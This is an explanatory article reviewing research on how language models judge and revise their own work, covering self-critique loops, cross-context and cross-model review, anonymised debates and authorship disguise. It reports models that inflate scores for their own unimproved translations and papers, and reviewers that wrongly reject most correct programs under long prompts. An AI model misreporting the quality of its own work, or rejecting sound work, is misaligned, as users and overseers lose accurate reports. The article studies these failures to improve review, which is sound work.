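Both sums run over all pairs *i*, *j*. For the four texts in the example, the sums are 24 and 36, which gives a skewness of 1/3. The skewness is 0 if overrating and underrating mirror each other exactly, and 1 if the model overrates every text by the same amount.

Xu and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, through up to ten rounds of critique and revision, keeping a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. In the main task, the models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo) into English and listed the errors in each translation. Each major error subtracted 5 points and each minor error 1 point, on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 meant a perfect translation. In place of human judgement,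 the researchers used an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference version.

A graduate student also scored a sample of 50 Yoruba examples for three of the models. The table compares the student's average scores with the models' own.

| Model | Human score, first draft | Human score, after ten rounds | Own score, first draft | Own score, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
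| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

By the tenth round, the models reported almost no errors in translations that were no better than the first drafts. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points and its skewness from 0.452 to 0.692. In one example, the source sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4's first translation described rats that had developed it. Over two revisions, GPT-4 replaced "At this point" with "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" with "clarified" and then "elaborated". The score it gave its translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 at both the start and the end.

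Revision did help in some respects. The later translations scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency and ease of understanding. In a second task, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 included every word in only about 2% of its first drafts but in about 20% by the fifth round. After that it stopped improving, and it still overestimated how well it had done. Bias also grew on a set of 100 mathematics problems.

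### Why the scores rise

The translation prompts contained a source sentence, a translation, and an instruction to act as an annotator of machine translation. None of them stated that the model had written the translation, so self-attribution, whether by a label or by position, can't explain the growing bias.

Part of the growth probably comes from the rule for keeping revisions. Suppose every version of a text deserves a 6, and the model gives each one 5 or 7 at random. The first score averages 6. If the loop keeps a revision only when it scores higher than the current version, then after ten revisions the version it has kept scores 7 unless all eleven scores were 5, which happens once in 2,048 cases. The average score rises by almost a point, even though quality hasn't changed and the model doesn't favour its own text.

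Another of their experiments shows that selection alone can increase the bias. Three open-weight models wrote between 1 and 32 translations of each Yoruba sentence and kept the one they scored highest, without revising anything. With 32 candidates instead of one, the bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 points for LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE. The bias would also rise if a judge picked the best of 32 translations written by someone else.

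But selection doesn't explain why the models overrated their first drafts. General leniency also seems an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations by a separate system. When the models paraphrased these translations, their bias rose, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models scored them as if they were better. This is the study's best evidence that models prefer their own text specifically, and it fits the idea that they favour familiar text.

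Outside feedback improved both the scores and the translations. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own critiques with those of InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with the reference version. It identified the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply the correction. Over five rounds, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved steadily. In the example with the mice, the human score for GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 could evidently repair the sentence once it was shown where the errors were. However, InstructScore had access to a good translation, which most users of a translation tool don't have.

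Larger model size also helped. LLaMA2's bias stopped growing after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All these models are old now, so the amount of bias they showed is weak evidence about current models.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

The success with InstructScore suggests that models mostly need help finding their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested this by measuring error detection and correction separately. Three older models attempted the same 500 school mathematics problems, and each then judged and tried to correct its own wrong solutions. The table gives the results in per cent. The last column is the best correction rate over up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

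| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected in one attempt | Corrected over several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 60.8 |

GPT-3.5 recognised 137 wrong solutions but corrected only 45. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 and corrected 43, so it must have corrected at least 28 solutions that it had not marked as wrong in the separate test. It may have solved those problems again and got different answers.

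In the recognition test, models were asked whether "this solution" was correct, with no mention of an author. Claude 3 Haiku still missed nine in ten of its own errors. GPT-3.5's score of 81.5% may overstate its ability to spot errors, because the test included only wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

A model can correct fewer of its errors with a bad critique than with none. When GPT-3.5 received its own guess about which step was wrong, its correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. The paper reports that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected more of its 30 errors with a hint (8) than without one (5). Thirty errors are too few to be confident in that difference, or in the finding that this stronger model corrects a smaller share of its mistakes.

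*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports that recognising errors did not lead to better answers. One task, MalAlgoQA, has 709 questions in which the model sees an answer to a mathematics problem and picks which of four explanations would lead to it. Five models answered and then reconsidered, and none gained more than about half a percentage point. Human annotators improved from 83.0% to 88.0% under the same conditions. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, did slightly worse on the second attempt.

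The five main models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they were better than chance at picking out their errors. This may not be enough to improve accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, then changes 5% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It loses 4 right answers and changes 6 wrong ones, so it must correct 4 of those 6 to break even. If it guessed among the three remaining options, it would correct only 2 on average.

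To test error correction separately from error detection, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the percentage of wrong answers that the models then corrected.

| Model | First answer | Reconsidered alone | Told right or wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
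|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 79.1 | 86.5 | 33.4 |

A model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. Mistral and Llama were right only half as often, and the best of the five models, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 41.3%. Much of the signal's benefit came from stopping the models from abandoning right answers.

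Reconsidering did more harm when the models estimated a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. The average squared error rose for all five models, by 5% to 29%. The prompt asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When the researchers instead asked them to change the rating only if there was a specific error, reconsidering did less harm, but still some.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by looking at its own answer again, because the answer contains no new information. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human annotators had no new information either and still improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on a test of reasoning about time, scoring 54.8% when it reconsidered its answers, compared with 53.0% when it answered afresh. This gain was statistically significant, although Tao and colleagues report that no model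 improved significantly.

### Self-revision in research papers

The tasks so far required a few sentences at most, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied self-critique and revision in projects that took hours. Three coding agents produced 117 computer science papers: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent scored its own research idea, experiments and finished paper, and revised any that scored below a threshold, for up to three rounds. The table gives the percentage of revisions that raised the agent's own score, with the average change in points in brackets.

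| Agent | Idea | Experiments | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100 (+2.1) | 88 (+2.2) | 43 (0.0) |
| Codex | 35 (+0.4) | 78 (+2.0) | 64 (+1.5) |
| Kimi Code | 100 (+3.0) | 91 (+2.2) | 61 (+1.6) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-revision is effective for ideas and experiments but of limited use for writing. However, the agents gave these scores themselves, so higher scores may not mean better work. The threshold also exaggerates the gains. Some work falls below it only because the agent happened to score it harshly, and that work would tend to score higher the second time even if nothing had changed.

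Kimi Code's score for its experiments never fell after a revision, but human inspectors found that 77% of its papers did not match the underlying results or code. The revisions may still have improved work that was even worse before. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

All three agents then reviewed every paper, with access to its code and results. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

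| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Kimi Code gave scores that averaged 2.8 points higher than Codex's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such differences in severity matter more than self-favouring. A comparison that Gabriel Wu proposed for confessions measures self-favouring while cancelling out differences in reviewer strictness and paper quality. The three scores that agents gave their own papers average 4.5, and the six they gave other agents' papers average about 4.0, a difference of about half a point.

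Some of even this half-point may reflect accuracy rather than favouritism. Codex preferred its own papers by the widest margin, but its papers also had the fewest mismatches and invented references, and a reviewer that gives accuracy the most weight could prefer them for that reason. If a revision loop stopped at a score of 5, the choice of reviewer would affect the outcome far more than whether the reviewer had written the paper.

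### If a stranger had written the draft

Tao and colleagues came close to testing what happens without self-attribution. They told the model that the answer it was reconsidering came from "another annotator", even when it was the model's own. The models still failed to improve, so attributing the answer to someone else is not enough to make revision work. The study had no matching condition with the words "your answer", so we don't know whether self-attribution would have made the results worse.

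The models also changed their own answers less often than other models' answers, even though the prompt attributed both to another annotator. A model that rereads a question will often reach the same answer, which could explain the difference without the model favoring its own work. The extra changes to other models' answers did not reliably improve them. With film ratings, almost every pairing of two models made the ratings worse.

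The experiment in which models were told whether their answers were right gives a rough upper limit on how much better error recognition could help. GPT-4o got about 20 of every 100 questions wrong, and when it knew which ones, it corrected about 7 of them. If self-attribution only keeps a model from noticing its errors, removing it could not have helped GPT-4o more than this on these questions. The prompt in this experiment said "your previous answer", so the limit might be somewhat higher if attribution also makes errors harder to fix.

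Attribution probably matters more when the whole loop runs in one conversation, because the draft is then in the assistant turn, where Khullar and colleagues found that models approved more unsafe code. Xu and colleagues showed their models only the latest version, so a loop in a single conversation could add this leniency to the bias they measured.

A model that took the draft for someone else's would then be less likely to stop too early. But further rounds help only if the revisions fix more errors than they introduce. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two, so stopping at the first draft would have given the best results.

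## Ways of getting a more critical review

A text's place in the conversation, a statement about who wrote it, and its style can all mark it as the model's own. A user can remove any of these signals or ask a different model to review the text. But these remedies have drawbacks, and some make a model reject good text as well as bad.

### Reviewing in a new conversation

A new conversation takes the text out of the assistant turn and drops the history of how the model wrote it. Suppose a model has just written `last_items`. In the same conversation, a user would typically ask:

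> Is the function you just wrote correct?

In a new conversation, with any memory features off, the user could paste the function and write:

> This function should return the last n entries of a list, for any n from 0 to the length of the list. Does it? If not, give an input for which it fails.

The second prompt states the requirement because the reviewer can no longer see the original request. It also asks for a failing input so the user can check the complaint.

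A developer can do the same inside a product by sending the draft in a user message without the conversation history. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, moving answers to the user turn also improved calibration. Copying the draft into a new message in the same conversation is less effective, because the original stays in the assistant turn.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews made in the original conversation with reviews made in a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 texts (ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and five errors for each, 150 errors in all. The same model then reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions. In two conditions, it had the full conversation history and reviewed the text either once or a second time with its first review available. In the other two, it worked in a new session with either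 the text alone or the text and the original request.

Song measured precision, the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that the review finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the averages over all the reviews, in per cent.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
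| New session, text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The review in a new session did significantly better than the second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but its 1.5-point lead over a single self-review was not significant (*p* = 0.26). The single self-review is the closer comparison, because the review in a new session is also a single pass. The experiment is therefore better evidence against repeating a self-review than for moving it to a new session.

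These figures come from the second version of the paper, which withdraws some claims made in the first. Song originally reported that the new session scored highest in all three runs, but it did so only in the first run. Its F1 scores were 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%. Song also excluded one run of the single self-review because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and nobody could confirm that they were the model's unedited output. Including that run would have made the new session's lead over the single self-review significant. The records of the other runs contain no raw output either.

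The same-session reviews were also in Korean and the new-session reviews were in English, while the program that matched them to the planted errors used Korean descriptions. Language could have affected the scores in either direction. Only planted errors counted, so reporting a genuine mistake in Claude's original text lowered a reviewer's precision.

Song used new sessions to check the paper itself. One found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one found 10 problems with the references, including invented co-authors. But the first published version still contained the false claim about the three runs, so several reviews in new sessions can all miss an important error.

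A review in a new session takes few extra tokens. Song estimates about 5,000, while a typical working session holds more than 50,000. However, the reviewer loses information, such as why the author rejected an obvious alternative. Adding the original request didn't help in Song's experiment, but a tutorial mostly explains its own purpose, while code often depends on unstated conventions.

### Separate reviewers in practice

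Some coding tools already separate writing from review. Song ran the new-session reviews through the Agent tool in Claude Code, which starts a separate session with its own context window. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, Kleene, at the Japanese company GA technologies. Kleene runs inside a developer's coding agent and checks changes before a human reviews them. It starts several subagents, which are separate model sessions without the conversation history. One type works from the source code alone, another can consult outside sources, and a third reads rules that Kleene has extracted from the company's past code reviews.

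Over 65 days, developers ran 942 of these reviews. The subagents produced 13,287 comments, and Kleene withheld about 42% of them. Before reporting a problem, a subagent has to check whether the problem could cause a fault or future maintenance work, whether it affects others who write similar code, and whether the evidence would persuade the developer. If any of these checks fails, the subagent withholds the comment. The deployment shows that separate reviewers are practical at a working company, but Asada and colleagues did not compare them with same-session review, so we don't know whether they find more errors.

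In a small experiment in the same study, a fresh reviewer found more problems when it was given the right background. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 20 constructed code changes, ten of which contained a problem it should report. With no knowledge of the company's conventions, it fully identified 3 of the ten problems and made unwarranted demands on 4 of the other ten changes. With the relevant discussion from a past review, those numbers were 8 and 6, and with the rule extracted from that discussion, they were 10 and 4. The changes covered only five rules, and the researchers supplied the relevant rule each time, whereas a real reviewer would have to find it. Still, a user who moves a review to a new conversation should probably copy over the requirements and conventions, and leave out the discussion of how the draft came about.

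### Saying that someone else wrote it

When a user pastes a model's draft into a new chat, the model may take it for the user's work and flatter them. Goedecke, in *When you should lie to the language model*, advises people who want honest criticism to pretend that their work is someone else's. He gives his blog posts to a model with the statement "I did not write this blog post, I'm reviewing it for somebody else". He reports that the model's replies used to begin with praise but now contain only criticism, and that asking for critical feedback had worked less well.

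This is one practitioner's experience, with no measurements, and more criticism isn't necessarily better criticism. Goedecke had written the posts himself and hid his authorship to prevent sycophancy, whereas self-attribution bias concerns the model's authorship. With a draft that the model wrote, a user can hide the model's authorship by taking the draft out of the assistant turn, and can reduce the reason to flatter by not claiming the draft as their own.

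The risk of flattery probably depends on what the user claims. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, models often deferred to a user who insisted on an answer, so "Here is my function, which I think is right" is a worse way to ask for a review than "Here is a function".

The user doesn't need to lie to avoid claiming authorship. If the model wrote the draft, "I did not write this" is true. The options for `last_items` would be:

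| Wording in a new conversation | Effect on apparent authorship |
|---|---|
| "Please review my function." | Claims the model's work for the user |
| "Please review this function." | Names no author, though the model may assume it is the user |
| "Please review this function. I did not write it." | Rules out the user truthfully |
| "A colleague wrote this function. Please review it." | Names a false author |

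Naming a false author replaces one cue about authorship with another. In the study by Chae and colleagues, the label "another language model" lowered scores. An invented colleague might do the same, or raise the score if the model treats the colleague as an expert. In a company's software, the false statement also ends up in logs, where someone investigating a fault later may believe it. A service with memory may carry the claim into other conversations. Goedecke had a related concern when he checked his own post in a private mode, because he worried that a stored copy would reveal the trick.

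Statements about authorship had little effect on the code ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected, so they are unlikely to fix an otherwise poor review. They may have more effect when a product has to keep the draft in the assistant turn, as a label did for Gemma in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. For a review in a new conversation, neutral wording is more honest than naming a false author, and no experiment here shows that a false author works better.

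### Removing names from a debate

In some systems, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then settle the result by majority vote. Each copy, or agent, can see which answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested what happens when the prompt hides which answer is the agent's own. The standard prompt introduces the agent's own answer with "This was your most recent opinion" and then gives the "other agents' opinions". The anonymous version labels the answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and lists them in random order.

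For cases where two agents disagreed, the researchers measured how often an agent switched to the other's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). They model the gap between these rates as

conformity − obstinacy = [(*a*<sub>peer</sub> − *a*<sub>own</sub>) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)] / *A*

Here *a* is the agent's prior belief in each answer, *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of who gave it, and *A* is the total of all beliefs after the update. Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 3 in each answer, then adds 3 for the other agent's answer and 1 for its own. *A* is then 10, and the gap is (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.2. Since the agents are copies of one model, differences in belief should cancel out on average, and hiding the names should bring the gap close to zero.

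Hiding the agents' names made a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters defer less to the other agent on medical questions. With the names shown, the model switched to the other agent's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. With the names hidden, the rates were 51% and 49%. Across five models and four sets of questions, hiding the names reduced deference in 18 of 20 cases. Only Mistral 7B, on two of the sets, had given its own answers extra weight when the names were shown.

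Anonymity mostly made these models stand by their own answers more. That can be useful, because models that deferred to a peer often replaced right answers with wrong ones. On medical questions, hiding the names made the Qwen model 64% less likely to abandon a right answer when the peer was wrong, but only 15% less likely to correct a wrong answer when the peer was right. But someone who uses anonymity to make a model more critical of its own work may get the opposite result.

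Apart from using names, the standard prompt encourages deference by instructing the agent to base its new answer on the other agents' opinions and by always putting those opinions last. The anonymous prompt changes both, so some of the improvement could come from either change rather than from removing the names. The theory also doesn't fit every model. For Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, removing the names should have brought the gap close to zero, but it went from +0.15 to −0.16.

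Anonymising a debate takes almost no work, since the developer only rewrites the prompt. It helps less in an ordinary review, where there may be just one text and an unlabelled prompt has no names to remove.

### Disguising the style

Even an unlabelled text keeps its author's style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide that style by changing the words. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, with a short reason for each answer. Each model then chose between its own answer and another model's, seeing the pair in both orders. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one right answer, and were most interested in those where the judge's own answer was wrong.

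In the smallest change tested, a separate Llama model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows, for four of the nine judges, the percentage of cases in which the judge then correctly preferred the rival's answer to its own wrong one.

| Judge | Original text | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 |
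| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 |

The gains are real but small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Lower quality in the altered answers doesn't seem to explain the effect. Human annotators saw no difference between the original and altered answers in 500 examples, and the change had much less influence on judges that had written neither answer. When Mahbub and Feng also counted cases where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell slightly for the other three.

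A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. The researchers asked each judge to rewrite the rival's answer in its own style, so that the two answers would differ only in content. Judges then recognised their own answers more often and favoured them more. With no difference in style, they seem to have picked the answer they agreed with. Rewording can't solve this, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will prefer it whoever wrote it. Part of what the researchers call harmful self-preference may therefore be an inability to tell which answer is right, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also suggests.

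Tests on code give another reason to doubt the explanation. Another model restyled programs written by the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, without changing their output. The judge then chose GPT-3.5's correct program over its own faulty one 55% of the time, up from 23%. But its ability to recognise its own code in these pairs hardly changed (14% before and after), so the restyling must have helped in some other way. The samples also seem small.

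Disguising the style requires an extra model call, and the rewrite can change the meaning. In the code test, about 2% of rewritten programs no longer gave the same output, and the researchers discarded them. Someone reviewing a single function this way would also have to match each review comment to the original code. Mahbub and Feng tested only comparisons between two answers, so disguise may or may not help a model find an error in a single text.

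### Using a different model

A different model has no history with the text and usually a different style, but it also has different abilities. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second model can help or harm. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems, then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and a "submitted solution" with no author. It could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests determined which programs worked.

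| Writer | Reviewer | Passed, in per cent | Fixed | Broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 91.4 | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4 | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8 | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| Codex | none | 71.6 | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5 | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7 | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

Review by a different model improved Codex's programs but made Claude's worse. Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 failures, while Codex fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 failures and broke 13 of Claude's working programs. Codex also fixed 21 of its own failures, which is hard to reconcile with a strong unwillingness to fault its own code. However, the reviewer did not see the earlier conversation, and the evidence that models are lenient towards their own work is weak in that setting anyway.

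Xiang and colleagues read selected cases and suggest that harmful reviews tended to replace a sound approach with a new one, while helpful ones repaired a detail. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. They did not count rewrites. The prompt may have encouraged rewrites, since the reviewer had to produce a program even when nothing needed fixing.

Some fixes also had nothing to do with programming. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading Codex's answer. Each such case makes Codex look worse as a writer and the review look more useful. The paper doesn't report how many there were.

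A user choosing a reviewer should consider its ability before its independence. Having Claude review Codex's programs more than doubled the cost per task and produced slightly fewer working programs than Claude alone. No reviewer improved Claude's first drafts. These results cover two models and one kind of task, and reviewers that can run code may do much better.

### Training a model to report its faults

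A developer can also leave in place every signal that the answer is the model's own and train the model to be candid about it, as in the confessions method that Gabriel Wu works on. Because the model reports on its answer in the same conversation, the training would have to overcome the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in that setting. Tsui's retraining of a small Llama model gives some reason to think it could. Users can't retrain commercial models, but they can add "Wait" after an answer if the service lets them continue the model's turn.

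### When a stricter review is less accurate

A reviewer can also be too critical. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), five models judged whether short programs met their written requirements. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct program and a buggy one. The shortest prompt required only a yes or no. A longer one also required an explanation, and the longest required a corrected program if the answer was no.

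The longer prompts made GPT-4o much stricter. On the HumanEval tasks, it wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt and 73.2% with the longest. On the MBPP tasks, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became stricter, but by less. Its false rejections on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation had the opposite effect on HumanEval, making it accept more buggy programs and reject fewer correct ones.

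How much a stricter prompt helps a user depends on how common bugs are. Suppose a model writes 100 functions, 10 of them buggy, and GPT-4o reviews them at its HumanEval rates. With the shortest prompt, it flags nearly all the buggy functions and about 24 of the 90 good ones. With the longest, it flags all 10 buggy functions and about 66 good ones. The longest prompt therefore catches at most one more bug and adds about 42 false alarms.

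Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons for false rejections. Nearly half were claims of a logic error, often without an example to prove it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. It may therefore help to ask the reviewer to cite the requirement a program violates and give an input that shows the failure. Jin and Chen recommend this kind of evidence but did not test a prompt that asks for it.

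They tested a filter that runs the code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, the filter ran both versions and accepted the original if it passed the tests and the fix did no better. The average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though for some models slightly more buggy programs were accepted. However, the filter used each task's official tests, and someone who has good tests can run them before asking for a review. The improvement would probably be smaller when good tests are missing, which is when people most need a reviewer. The models tested are also older, and current models may reject fewer correct programs.

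### What to measure before adopting a remedy

The relevant figures are how many errors the review misses and how many false alarms it raises on text the model itself wrote. Planted errors and other models' drafts are easier to collect, but using them can hide bias in how the model judges its own writing.

To get these figures, a team can have the model produce drafts for its usual kind of task, then use tests or careful human checks to find the faulty ones. The model then reviews each draft both in the original conversation and with the proposed remedy. The set must include good drafts too, so that the team can measure false alarms. If the reviewer also rewrites the text, the team should count how many faulty drafts it fixes and how many good ones it breaks, as Xiang and colleagues did. The team should also run the reviews more than once, because Song's scores varied so much between runs.

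Suppose a team tests 200 functions, 40 of them faulty, with these invented results:

| Review | Faulty functions missed | Good functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 24 | 8 |
| New conversation | 14 | 20 |

The new conversation misses 10 fewer bugs and raises 12 more false alarms. If a missed bug costs *c*<sub>miss</sub> and a false alarm costs *c*<sub>alarm</sub>, the change pays off when

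10 × *c*<sub>miss</sub> > 12 × *c*<sub>alarm</sub>

A team whose bugs reach customers would probably accept this trade, but a team that checks every flag by hand and has good tests later in the process might not. Teams should also include the cost of the extra model calls in the comparison, and repeat the comparison when they change models, because the bias varies so much between models.
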